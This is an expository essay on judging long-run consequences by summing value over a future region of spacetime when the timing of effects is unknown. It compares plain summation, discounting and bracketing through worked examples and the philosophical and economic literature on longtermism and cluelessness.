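# Judging long-run outcomes by their total over a future region of spacetime when the timing of effects is unknown

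## What it means to sum value over a region of the future

Anyone who judges actions by their consequences has to decide how to treat effects in the distant future. A dam, a constitution or the loss of a species makes a difference for centuries, mostly to people who do not exist yet. Philosophers and economists have worked out several ways to include such effects when comparing options, but all of them are hard to apply because an evaluator can seldom say when the effects will occur.

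The familiar way to describe a future effect is with a dated forecast, such as "this will save ten lives in 2140". We can also make a claim about the total value over a stretch of the future, such as "the next thousand years will contain more value if we do this". A person can have good reason to believe such a claim even if she can't make a dated forecast.

Suppose a sealed vault holds a store of crop seeds, and that once in the next thousand years, in a century nobody can predict, a blight will destroy the crop on which most people live. Farmers will replant from the store, saving many people who would otherwise starve. The thousand years as a whole will therefore contain fewer famine deaths if the store exists. An official would still struggle to defend it with dated forecasts, because a forecast for any particular century, such as "the store will save lives in the twenty-fifth century",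 is probably false.

### Locations, regions and totals

To add up value, an evaluator must first decide what holds it. A *location of value* is a unit that holds value and that she counts once in the sum. It could be a person, a person at a moment, or a small region of spacetime. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) use the term "beneficiaries", and suggest that these could be either short episodes in people's lives or small cells that together cover all of spacetime without overlapping. Cells are easier to work with when the future is remote, because almost any action alters who meets whom, and so who is later born. An evaluator therefore cannot compare how each person alive in 2700 fares under two options, but she can compare how much value the Nile valley will hold in 2700 under each.

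Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, gives every point of spacetime a number for the value of the events there. The pain of a stubbed toe counts at the place and time of the stubbing, and a point where nothing of value happens can get zero. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite utility*, prefers "people at times", meaning whoever is born at a given time rather than any particular individual. The choice makes no difference for most of what follows, but it matters a good deal when the sum runs over people whose identity depends on the action.

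The *future region* is the part of later spacetime whose value the evaluator adds up. It might be the next 1,000 years on Earth, or everything that our actions can causally reach. The larger region has a natural boundary because no influence travels faster than light. Wilkinson compares only outcomes that are identical everywhere outside the agent's causal future, on the ground that nobody can change the past, so ignoring everything outside that region doesn't affect the comparison. A shorter region can leave out differences between the options. If the blight comes in year 1,200, an official who adds up only the next 1,000 years will count the cost of the seed store but miss its whole benefit.

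The *regional total* is the sum of value over all locations in the region. If $R$ is the region and $u_i$ is the value at location $i$, positive when things go well there and negative when they go badly, then

$$U = \sum_{i \in R} u_i.$$

To compare two options, the evaluator needs to know only the difference between the total value the next millennium would contain under each, not the totals themselves.

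The formula assumes *additivity*, meaning that the value of an outcome is the sum of the values at its locations. It also assumes *impartiality*, meaning that when or where a life occurs does not in itself change its value, so every location has the same weight in the sum.

Neither is beyond dispute, and it helps to see exactly where a critic would alter the sum. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, sets out the value function that most economists use when they compare policies across generations. In its simplest form it is

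$$V = \sum_t \Delta(t) \sum_i w(i,t),$$

where $w(i,t)$ is the well-being of person $i$ at time $t$, and $\Delta(t)$ is the weight that well-being at that time receives. Set $\Delta(t)$ to 1 at every date and the result is a regional total with persons at moments as its locations. Let it fall below 1 for later dates and it becomes a *discount factor*, a weight that reduces the value of an effect according to its date. Impartiality is thus a claim about $\Delta$, while additivity is a claim about the summation signs. Greaves notes that egalitarians reject additivity, since on their view the goodness of an outcome depends on how people's lives compare with one another, and that even a utilitarian may doubt that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments. She adds that anyone who uses the formula to compare futures with different numbers of people has committed herself to total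 utilitarianism, on which an extra happy life makes the outcome better.

An evaluator hardly ever knows what the total will be, so she works with its *expected value*, which is the average of the possible totals weighted by their probabilities. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, explain expected value with a lottery ticket. A 1% chance of £300 has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3. To find the expected total for a region, the evaluator lists the ways the future might go under an option, multiplies the region's total in each by that future's probability, and adds the results.

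### Not knowing when, how much, or whether for good or ill

*Timing uncertainty* is not knowing when an effect will occur. In the seed-store case, the official is uncertain only about timing. This does not undermine the comparison, because the deaths the store prevents have the same weight in the sum whichever century they would have occurred in.

In practice, the official will usually also be unsure how large the effect is, because the size depends on the date. Two billion people may depend on the crop in one century and ten billion in another. If she can put probabilities on the different sizes, she can average over them. She also has to allow for a *nullifying event*, which is a later event that ends the difference an earlier action made. For example, the store might burn down, or an army might loot it, before the blight arrives. This possibility lowers the expected benefit of the store,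 perhaps nearly to zero, but doesn't turn the benefit into a harm.

Not knowing whether an effect is good or bad is a more serious problem. Farmers who trust the store might stop growing the older varieties they keep as insurance and plant one strain everywhere, which would make a blight more likely and more widespread. If the official cannot say whether this danger outweighs the benefit, she does not know whether the store raises or lowers the total, and adding up a longer stretch of the future will not tell her. Kollin and colleagues point out that this kind of ignorance need not grow with distance in time, since a person can know less about an earlier effect than about a later one.

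We may be unable to compare two options even when we know whether each will do good or harm. Suppose the official must choose between the seed store and a sea wall, and is sure that each will do some good. If she has no idea how much, she may still be unable to say which total is larger.

### Comparing options without exact probabilities

Calculating an expected value requires a probability for every possible outcome. An evaluator can estimate probabilities for next year's harvest from past records, but she has no records for the effects of an action over a thousand years, and she knows that she has failed to think of many of the possibilities. Kollin and colleagues hold that any single probability is arbitrary in such conditions. They model her beliefs as a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that are each compatible with her evidence.

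She then compares two options under every distribution in the set. One option is better if its expected total is at least as high under all of them and higher under at least one. The options are equally good if their expected totals are the same under all of them. If each option has the higher expected total under some distributions, the result is an *indeterminate comparison*.

An example that Kollin and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen shows how this happens. A donor can give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, or to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets save a child's life. But saving lives may increase the population, and the donor cannot tell whether that would speed up progress or help exhaust the world's resources. The model treats the child at risk of malaria, the child with a wish, and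 the whole future as one location each.

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | The future, if resources run out | The future, if they do not | Probability that resources run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 | anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Make-A-Wish Foundation | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 | 0.3 |

The expected total for Make-A-Wish is 1 + (0.3 × −100) + (0.7 × 50) = 6. For the malaria charity, it is 15 if the probability of running out is 0.3 and −60 if that probability is 0.8. Since 6 lies between −60 and 15, the comparison is indeterminate.

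The two figures are equal at a probability of 0.36. A donor who insisted on a single probability would buy bed nets if she chose 0.35 and grant the wish if she chose 0.4, though her evidence favours neither number. This small change in a probability that nobody knows how to estimate outweighs the large and certain difference between the two children, 10 units against 1.

An indeterminate comparison is also different from a tie. If two options were equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better option. Here the donor could raise the value of the wish from 1 to 5, and the new total of 10 would still lie between −60 and 15. The table contains no dates, and the donor would have the same problem even if she knew the year when resources would run out or recover, because she lacks a probability for whether her gift makes that outcome more likely.

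*Cluelessness* is the state in which it is indeterminate how options compare in their total consequences. Kollin and colleagues attribute to clueless consequentialists the rule that an option is permissible unless another is better. Under this rule, the donor may give to either charity. Some philosophers see this permissiveness as a reason to reject credal sets as a model of cluelessness. Kollin and colleagues reply that a model of belief should describe what a person believes, even if the accompanying choice rules are inconvenient. That seems right, but it leaves the donor without advice on which charity to choose.

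### Where the approach comes from

Utilitarians have long added up value without regard to date. Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, defined the greatest happiness as the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain, and wrote that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". The one reason he allowed for treating posterity differently was that our effects on it are more uncertain. He also saw that the sum grows with the number of people, and concluded that population should increase until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest. He acknowledged that such exactness looks odd beside the rough guesses people can actually make, but argued that they will guess better if they keep the strict calculation in view.

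Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, applied the same outlook to how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed that enjoyments and sacrifices at different times can be calculated independently and added, and he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". On his illustrative figures, a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it. Ramsey's imaginary community lasts for ever, so he added up the amount by which its enjoyment falls short of the highest attainable level, which he named Bliss, rather than the enjoyment itself. He did this because the total shortfall can be finite.

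Infinite ethics studies how to compare outcomes, such as endless futures, that contain infinitely many locations of value. In *Infinite Utilitarianism* (2004), these locations may be people, times or other units. When the plain sum is infinite or undefined, an evaluator can still compare how value is arranged in space and time. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan developed this idea in 1997. In Wilkinson's adaptation of their method, an evaluator adds up the value within a growing distance of a starting point and checks whether one outcome stays ahead. The use of spacetime regions in discussions of cluelessness comes from this literature.

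*Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future are a main, or the main, determinant of which actions are best. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, give a looser version, on which positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The argument rests largely on how many locations the region contains. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley suppose that humanity has only a 0.1% chance of surviving for the billion years that the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people in each century, and still get an expected 100 trillion future people. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, say that the most direct argument from such numbers assumes additivity, impartiality and neutrality about risk, which here means ranking options by expected value.

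An evaluator can handle effects of unknown timing in three competing ways. She can sum over the whole future region, giving every location equal weight. She can apply a discount factor that shrinks with time, or ignore everything after a certain year. Or she can use *bracketing*, which means deciding by the locations where she can compare the options and setting the others aside. In the case of the seed store, a life saved counts the same in any century if she sums, but counts for less the later the blight comes if she discounts. If she brackets, she first has to work out at which locations she can tell whether the store does any good.

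## The case for summing over the whole region

A short calculation lets an evaluator ignore the date of an effect, but it assumes additivity, and most of the serious objections are to that assumption.

### Why the date drops out

Suppose an action will produce a single benefit of size $B$ at an unknown time $T$. If $T$ falls in the region $R$, the benefit adds $B$ to the regional total. If it falls outside, it adds nothing. Divide the region into centuries, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the benefit arrives in century $k$. The expected addition to the total is

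$$\sum_{k \in R} p_k B = B \sum_{k \in R} p_k = B \times P(T \in R).$$

The expected total depends only on the sum of the probabilities for the separate centuries. The official with the seed store may think the blight most likely in the first century, most likely in the last, or equally likely in all ten. As long as she is sure it will come within the thousand years, the store adds $B$ to the expected total.

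She doesn't need a probability for each century. Suppose her credal set contains every distribution that puts the blight somewhere in the next thousand years. The expected benefit in any one century could then be anywhere from 0 to $B$. But the expected addition to the total is $B$ under every distribution, so if the store costs less than $B$ to build and maintain, it is the better option under all of them. If she discounted future benefits, she would have to average the discount factor over the possible dates, and that average depends on every $p_k$.

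All this holds only if the region contains every date at which the effect may fall. If there is a 30% chance that the blight comes after year 1,000, an official who stops at year 1,000 credits the store with $0.7B$. If she has no idea how likely a late blight is, the credit could be anything from 0 to $B$, so her ignorance about dates matters again. A short region can also make a delayed harm look like a prevented one. Suppose a dyke holds back a flood from year 900 until year 1,100, and the flood then drowns just as many people. Over the first 1,000 years the dyke seems to prevent all those deaths, but over the first 1,200 it prevents none. Anyone who sums therefore has a reason to use the largest region she can, which is everything our actions can causally affect, though the total over such a region may be infinite.

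If the benefit varies with the date, dates matter again, but sometimes only a little. A store that would save between two and ten billion lives, depending on the century, has an expected benefit within that range however likely each date is. An official who thinks saving two billion lives would justify the store's cost can therefore build it without estimating the date.

### Two centuries that nobody can compare

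The seed-store case has only one benefit to place. Kollin and colleagues describe a harder case, in which two options have benefits in different places and nobody knows which option will benefit which place. Their case has three beneficiaries and includes no dates or story. It can be made into a case about timing, though they do not do this, by placing the first beneficiary in the present and the other two in later centuries. One of those centuries will be dry and the other wet, but nobody can tell which will come first. A town can build a reservoir, which helps in the dry century and provides a little fishing now, or a levee, which helps in the wet one.

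| Option and order of the centuries | Now | First later century | Second later century | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir, dry century first | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Reservoir, wet century first | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Levee, dry century first | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Levee, wet century first | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the dry century comes first. The town has no evidence about $p$, so its credal set includes every value from 0 to 1. In the first later century, the reservoir has an expected value of $10p$ and the levee $20(1-p)$, so the reservoir is better if $p$ is above two-thirds. In the second, the expected values are $10(1-p)$ and $20p$, so the reservoir is better if $p$ is below one-third. Neither option is therefore clearly better in either century taken alone. A planner who compares the options one period at a time will find only one clear difference, the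 unit of fishing, which favours the reservoir.

If she adds the values for the two centuries, $p$ cancels. The reservoir is worth $10p + 10(1-p) = 10$ over both centuries, and the levee is worth 20. With the present included, the levee's total is 20 and the reservoir's is 11, whichever century turns out dry. The fishing would have to be worth more than 10 units to change the result. Kollin and colleagues conclude that a comparison can be indeterminate for every member of a group but determinate for the group as a whole.

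This works because the town knows that one century will be dry and the other wet. If both might be dry or both wet, the totals could be 21 for the reservoir and 0 for the levee, or 1 for the reservoir and 40 for the levee, and a planner with no probabilities could not compare the totals either. Summing removes only ignorance about where a known amount of value will fall. How much the example shows about real decisions therefore depends on how often people know that something will happen but not when. Sometimes they do, as when geologists are confident that a fault will rupture within a few centuries but have no idea in which decade.

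### From the sum to the far future

The regions considered so far span a thousand years or less. If an evaluator extends the region to cover every time and place where people might live, the same assumptions lead to a much more controversial result.

Many people find impartiality the easiest assumption to accept once they see an example. Greaves and colleagues ask us to imagine choosing between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years, with no other consequences. It seems clear that we should save the two. They contrast this with money. Later pain hurts just as much, but a pound now is worth more than a pound in ten years, because we expect to be richer by then and an extra pound does less for a richer person.

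In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) assume impartiality and take the value of an option to be its expected value and the value of an outcome to be its total welfare. They can then split the region at some date, say a hundred years from now, and add the near-future and far-future sums to get the overall value. They argue that in the most important decisions we face, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

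The argument rests on the claim that the largest far-future benefit we can secure without harming the near future is many times the largest near-future benefit. To see why the thesis follows, suppose the far-future benefit is 100 and the near-future one is 1. The best option overall is then worth at least 100, so any option within 10% of the best is worth at least 90. At most 1 of that can come from the near future, so at least 89 comes from the far future. If we also set aside options that do net harm in the near future, no option can do more than 100 for the far future, so an option that does 89 is near-best there too.

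Greaves and MacAskill base their near-future figure on insecticide-treated bed nets, which save a life for about 4,000 dollars, and they leave out the nets' long-run effects. For the far future, they need a population and a way to affect it. They borrow estimates that there could be $10^{14}$ future lives if humanity stays on Earth for about a million years, $10^{27}$ if it spreads through the Solar System, and $10^{36}$ if it settles the Milky Way. The large numbers contribute most of the expected number of future lives. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves that number. But if we expect ten billion people per century for a million years, allowing a 1% chance of a trillion per century for a hundred million years raises it a hundredfold.

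As an example of how to affect that population, Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a 20-billion-dollar deflection system could halve the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity this century, from one in a million to one in two million. With an expected 100 trillion people to come, the smallest of the population figures above, that is equivalent to saving 50 million lives at 400 dollars each, about a tenth of the cost of saving a life with bed nets.

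This calculation doesn't require a date for any future life. Its inputs are the number of centuries, the number of people in each and the change in the probability that they exist. It makes no difference whether a million people live in the year 3000 or the year 300,000, for the same reason that the century of the blight made none. The result does depend on the effect lasting, since an asteroid defence achieves little if something else kills everyone soon afterwards. It also relies on counting each additional life as adding to the total. Someone who cares about making people's lives go well, but not about creating additional people, would reject the 50 million. Greaves and colleagues reply that such a person still has reason to focus on the far future, because lasting climate damage, for instance, would make life worse for whoever is alive.

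Many people think that we may sometimes do less than the best, so a larger total does not by itself create a duty. Greaves and colleagues therefore add the premise that we must do what has the best effects when those effects are much better than the alternatives and the extra sacrifice is comparatively small. By that standard, we must wade into a pond to save a drowning child, but we need not wade in to fetch her football. People who accept summing over the whole region can still dispute this premise.

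### What a total leaves out

Two very different futures can have the same total. A thousand years of steady improvement has the same total as those centuries in reverse order, and ten centuries worth 10 each have the same total as one century worth 100 followed by nine worth nothing. A critic may think that the order or spread of value matters, and that a sum is the wrong measure because it ignores both.

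Some of the information a total seems to hide is lost only because the wrong quantity was added up. If the official added up tonnes of seed delivered over the millennium, a shipment that arrived a century after the famine would count in full. In a sum of value it would count for nothing, because it would save nobody. The sum of value therefore depends on one kind of timing, which is whether help arrives before the need. If the store is ready at time $S$ and the blight comes at time $T$, the expected addition to the total is $B \times P(S \le T \text{ and } T \in R)$. Suppose the blight is equally likely in each of the ten centuries and the store takes two centuries to fill. The store is then worth $0.8B$. If both events came three centuries later but still within the region, the total would be the same, because their order would not change.

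The spread of good fortune over time is also less of a problem than it looks. Harvey and Østerdal (2011), in *Discounting Models for Outcomes over Continuous Time*, study preferences between whole histories, where a history $x$ gives the outcome $x(t)$ at each instant $t$. They ask what a person has to accept for her preferences to take the form

$$V(x) = \int_0^H a(t)\, v(x(t))\, dt,$$

where $H$ is the end of the period, $v$ measures how good an outcome is at an instant, and $a(t)$ is the weight of that instant. Nothing requires $v$ to rise in proportion to income or consumption. If $v$ is the square root, two centuries with a consumption of 5 each score about 4.5 together, while one century at 10 and one at 0 score about 3.2. An evaluator can thus prefer an even spread and still add.

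A person whose preferences take the integral form cannot care about order for its own sake. Harvey and Østerdal prove that, over a bounded period, preferences take this form if and only if they meet seven conditions. The weaker conditions are that the person can rank any two histories, that her rankings are transitive and continuous, and that she ranks a history higher if it is better at every moment. Another condition makes $v$ the same function at all times. Two more limit the weights. Putting the better of two events first can't make things worse, and the present can't matter infinitely more than a later time.

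The remaining condition, independence, is the one a critic of additivity should examine. It requires that if two histories are identical during some interval, changing what happens in that interval in the same way in both does not change how we rank them.

A person who dislikes decline will break this rule. Suppose she scores a history by adding up the values of its centuries and subtracting 3 for every fall from one century to the next. Compare history A, whose second and third centuries are worth 4 and 6, with history B, whose second and third centuries are worth 6 and 5. If the first century is worth 3 in both, A scores 13 and B scores 11, so she prefers A. If the first century is worth 5 in both, A scores 12 and B scores 13, so she prefers B. Her preference between the two versions of the later centuries depends on the value of the first century, even though that value is the same in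 both histories.

Her view is coherent, and many people would share some of it. But it means she can no longer compare two options by looking only at the places where they differ. She also has to know about the rest of history, and she knows very little about remote centuries. Independence is valuable to her mainly because it lets her leave out what she does not know, provided it is the same under both options. That is a good practical reason to want the condition to be true, but it does not show that a falling world is no worse than a rising one with the same total.

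The theorem allows the weights $a(t)$ to decline with time, so on its own it supports discounting as much as a plain sum. To get equal weights, an evaluator must again assume impartiality, here meaning that it makes no difference which of two events comes first. For an endless future, Harvey and Østerdal require the distant future to become arbitrarily unimportant, which rules out equal weights. Their earlier paper, *Integral-Value Models for Outcomes over Continuous Time* (2007), allowed equal weights by comparing only histories whose distant parts become arbitrarily unimportant. With equal weights, this excludes a history that stays equally good for ever. Their results thus support the plain sum over long but finite regions.

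### When the whole is more or less than the sum

Independence across times has a counterpart across people. The philosopher G. E. Moore believed in "organic unities", wholes whose value "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts" (quoted by Kollin and colleagues). Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average welfare, is not additive, and neither are many egalitarian views. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, ask how much such views actually differ from additive ones.

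Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or leave them as they are and create a trillion new people with a welfare of 1.5. Creating the new people gives a total of 1,510 billion rather than 20 billion, so a total utilitarian would create them. But the average would be about 1.495 rather than 2, so an average utilitarian would help the existing people, however many new people we could create. If average utilitarianism is right, the huge number of possible future people is a much weaker argument for longtermism.

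But the average has to include everyone, and most people who have ever lived are unaffected by the choice. These unaffected people are the background population. Suppose there are ten billion of them, with an average welfare of zero. The overall average is then 1 if we help the existing people and about 1.48 if we create the new ones, so average utilitarianism now favors creating the new people. By Tarsney and Thomas's formula, a background population of about 3.4 billion would have been enough to reverse the preference.

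A little algebra explains this. Let the background have $N$ members with average welfare $c$, and let an option add $n$ people whose welfare comes to $W$. The overall average is

$$\frac{W + cN}{n + N} = c + \frac{W - cn}{n + N}.$$

When $N$ is very large, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the ranking depends on $W - cn$. This is a sum to which each person contributes her welfare minus $c$. The average utilitarian therefore ranks options as an additive theory would if it counted a new life as making the world better only when its welfare is above $c$.

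Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for a range of other views. Several egalitarian theories come to agree with prioritarianism, an additive view that gives more weight to gains for the worse off. One exception ranks people from worst off to best off and reduces the weight on their welfare by a constant factor at each step. When the background population is large, this theory sometimes implies that adding an excellent life makes things worse because enough slightly better lives already exist. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and treat it as a reason to doubt the theory.

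The real background is certainly big. Tarsney and Thomas estimate it at about $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ individuals, counting only mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs. If we weight each animal by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, taking mice as typical, we still get about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today.

How far this helps the longtermist depends on the level $c$ and on the size of the future compared with the background. If the background consists mostly of small animals with short lives, $c$ is probably close to zero and the average utilitarian behaves much like a total utilitarian. If it consists mostly of flourishing alien civilisations, $c$ is high, and adding ordinary human lives would count as a loss. To see the effect of size, suppose future people have a welfare of 1.5 and the background is $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ individuals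 at zero. A future of $10^{14}$ people is small beside that, and doubling it nearly doubles its contribution to the average. But $10^{18}$ future people lift the average to about 0.9, and $10^{36}$ lift it only to 1.5. A total utilitarian thinks the larger of these last two futures is $10^{18}$ times as good and would accept a tiny chance of it in place of the smaller one, while an average utilitarian thinks it is less than twice as good. An average utilitarian can therefore accept the argument for protecting an Earth-sized future without accepting what longtermists say about galaxies.

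An average utilitarian who dislikes even this much agreement can refuse to count the background. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that the most principled way to do this is to average only over her future light cone, the part of spacetime that her actions could affect. They object that she might then improve her light cone while making the world as a whole worse. They also point out that her light cone contains a large background of its own, such as the wild animals of the next century, whose numbers hardly depend on most of our choices.

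Their strongest objection is a case in which two people with the same theory and full information defeat each other. Anna chooses first. She can create one person with welfare 0 who will be dead by the time Ben chooses, or one person with welfare −1 who will live afterwards. Ben then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6. If Anna creates the earlier person, Ben ignores that life because it lies in his past, and he creates the one person at 6 because that gives the higher average. Anna, who counts everyone, gets an average of 3. If she creates the later person instead, Ben has to include the −1. He then creates the three people at 5, because the average is 3.5 with them and 2.5 with the one person at 6. Anna prefers 3.5 to 3, so she deliberately creates the worse life to influence Ben.

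Anna and Ben would both have preferred the earlier person at 0 followed by the three people at 5, which averages 3.75 for Anna and 5 for Ben. Tarsney and Thomas leave readers to decide how damaging this is. Summing avoids this problem, because Anna would choose 0 over −1 and Ben would choose 15 over 6, whether or not Ben counted the past.

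## Weighting or cutting off effects by date

A plain sum gives a life saved in the year 3000 the same weight as a life saved tomorrow. Economists who evaluate public projects usually give the later life less weight. The philosopher Ord notes in *Robust longterm comparisons* that their default is a positive rate of pure time preference, such as 1% a year. "Pure" means that they discount a benefit only because it comes later. They allow separately for later people being richer and for the chance that those people never exist.

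Discounting at 1% a year makes little difference within a generation but an enormous difference over centuries. Ord notes that at this rate, damage that starts in 500 years and goes on for a billion years is less bad than a single year of the same damage today. A constant stream of damage that starts now and never ends has a total weight of 1/0.01, or 100 years. Starting it 500 years later multiplies that by $e^{-5}$, about 0.0067, which leaves two-thirds of a year.

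Anyone who uses such weights therefore needs a good reason for them. Defenders of the weights give several different reasons, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

### Caring less about later people

One defence of discounting is that people prefer earlier benefits, as interest rates seem to show, and that a government should respect what its citizens want. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, describe two dominant approaches to choosing a discount rate, one based on market prices and the other on ethics. But market prices reflect the choices of people who can trade now, which leaves out anyone born in 2300. Market prices also show how people discount money, which Ramsey kept apart from how they discount well-being. Someone who expects to be richer can discount future money without discounting future well-being.

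Ramsey thought that people discount later well-being only out of "weakness of the imagination". In their 1992 essay *Against the Social Discount Rate*, the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argue that an archer who shoots into a wood and wounds a stranger can't excuse herself by saying that the stranger was far away, and that distance in time is no better an excuse. They accept that later effects are often less certain or fall on richer people. But uncertainty and wealth don't vary neatly with the date, so an evaluator should account for each of them directly. Using a fixed discount rate instead gives absurd results. At 5% a year, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years.

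A better defence of time preference starts from partiality. Parents may favour their own children over strangers, and a generation might similarly favour its children and grandchildren over remote descendants. Philosophers call these reasons agent-relative because they depend on who is acting. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that moral philosophers broadly agree on a zero rate partly because they have neglected such reasons. He also discusses Parfit's objection that partiality gives us no reason to discount grave harms. For example, a father may buy a gift for his own daughter rather than a stranger's, but he may not gravely harm the stranger to pay for it.

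Partiality also doesn't justify a constant discount rate. We are hardly closer to people in 2500 than to people in 3000, yet a rate of 1% a year gives the earlier group nearly 150 times as much weight. And even if we may favour our grandchildren, it doesn't follow that the world is better when they benefit instead of others. An evaluator could leave the sum unweighted and treat partiality as a limit on how much she is obliged to do to increase it.

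### The chance that nobody is left to benefit

The other common defence appeals to the risk of extinction and makes no claim about the value of later lives. If humanity has a constant chance $h$ of dying out each year, the probability that anyone is alive after $t$ years is $e^{-ht}$, which falls exactly as weights do under a constant discount rate. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, makes the same point about a single idealised agent, which should discount later rewards geometrically if it has a fixed probability of surviving each step. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* bases its whole case for positive discounting on probability, and defends that case against Parfit and the philosopher John Broome. The rates it supports tend to be lower than those economists infer from behaviour.

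The objections from Ramsey and from Cowen and Parfit do not apply to this kind of weight. A life in the year 3000 has its full value if it occurs, and the weight is only the probability that it will. An evaluator who rejects time preference still has to multiply by this probability to calculate an expected value, because the seed store saves no one if the blight comes when nobody is alive.

The size of the rate is then a factual question. At a risk of 0.1% a year, a benefit 500 years away keeps about 61% of its weight, compared with 0.7% at a discount rate of 1%. The risk may also change over time, and some actions are meant to change it. An official who judges an asteroid defence using a fixed rate that includes the asteroid risk will miss the defence's main benefit, which is to lower that rate.

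A survival rate also doesn't cover every way in which a benefit can disappear. Ramsey called future wars and earthquakes the most serious factor his theory left out, and warned that a very low interest rate would not adequately account for them, because they destroy the principal as well as the interest. In the seed-store case, the survival rate covers the loss of the people who would eat the crop, but not the loss of the seeds. Losing the seeds counts as a nullifying event, which an evaluator has to estimate separately for each project.

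### Keeping the sum finite

A third defence comes from the mathematics of endless futures. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) considered how a planner values programmes of consumption that go on for ever. Without assuming impatience, he proved that five conditions imply it, at least for broad classes of programmes. Small changes in a programme make only small changes in its utility. What happens in the first period matters. Preferences about one period do not depend on what happens in the others. If the planner prefers one programme to another, she still does when both start a period later, after the same first period. There is a best programme and a worst one.

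The case of a weighted sum shows why. Since delaying two programmes by a period must not change their ranking, each period's weight has to be the same fraction $\beta$ of the weight before it. The best programme scores $v_{\max}$ in every period and the worst scores $v_{\min}$, so the gap between them is

$$(v_{\max} - v_{\min})(1 + \beta + \beta^2 + \dots).$$

If $\beta$ is 1, this gap is infinite and the planner cannot give both programmes a finite utility, so $\beta$ must be less than 1.

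HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* points out that, without discounting, a planner could justify destroying one generation for a minuscule gain to every later one, because a gain repeated for ever eventually adds up to more than any finite loss. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a permanent gain outweighs a loss only if it equals at least a hundredth of that loss each year. But discounting can also sacrifice people, as in work Asheim cites by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal on an economy that depends on an exhaustible resource. In their model, maximising discounted well-being at any positive rate undermines the well-being of generations in the far future, even when the economy could have kept everyone's well-being from ever falling.

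Population growth makes it harder to get a finite sum. Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, found that a planner in his model could avoid discounting if she compared welfare per head, but had to discount if she multiplied it by a population that grew indefinitely. He concluded that an endless future sets "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

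These results are a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to sum over an endless future with equal weights, but they are a poor argument for discounting at 1% a year. If the population stays constant, any positive rate makes the sum finite, and a rate of one part in a trillion a year would leave an effect a million years away with 99.9999% of its weight. The rate has to exceed the population's growth rate only if that growth never stops. If the region ends, however late, equal weights already give a finite sum.

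### How weights bring the date back

The official with the seed store needs to know when the blight will come only if the sum includes a discount factor. None of these authors works through her case, but the calculation is short.

Suppose the blight has the same chance of striking in every year, so that its date $T$ has an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda$ and an average delay of $1/\lambda$. With a discount rate of $r$, the expected weight on the benefit is

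$$E[e^{-rT}] = \int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-\lambda t} e^{-rt}\, dt = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + r}.$$

If $r$ is zero, the weight is 1 for any $\lambda$, which gives the plain sum again. If $r$ is 1% and the average delay is 100 years, the weight is 0.50. A blight certain to come in exactly 100 years would have a weight of $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

Uncertainty about the date raises the average weight because a discount factor falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Compared with a blight in 100 years, one that comes at once has a weight 0.63 higher, while one in 200 years has a weight only 0.23 lower. Even odds of these two dates give an average delay of 100 years but an average weight of 0.57, compared with 0.37 for a blight certain to come in 100 years. An official who looks up the average delay in a discount table will therefore undervalue the store.

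She also needs to know $\lambda$. Suppose her credal set includes every average delay from 50 to 500 years. The expected weight then falls from 0.67 at 50 years to 0.17 at 500. If the store costs $0.4B$, where $B$ is the undiscounted benefit, it is worth building under some of these distributions and not under others, so the comparison is indeterminate. Without the weights, the store would be worth building under all of them.

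If $r$ is a yearly risk of extinction, the same formula gives the probability that the blight comes before extinction. With a risk of 0.1% a year and an average delay of 100 years, the weight is 0.91. So even an evaluator who rejects time preference can't always ignore dates, but they matter to her only to the extent that the risk is real.

Discounting can also undo the clear result that summing gave in the three-location case, where a town chooses between a reservoir and a levee without knowing whether the dry century or the wet one comes first.

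Let $\delta$ be the discount factor per century.

| Order of the centuries | Reservoir | Levee | The levee is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry century first | 1 + 10δ | 20δ² | δ is above 0.585 |
| Wet century first | 1 + 10δ² | 20δ | δ is above 0.051 |

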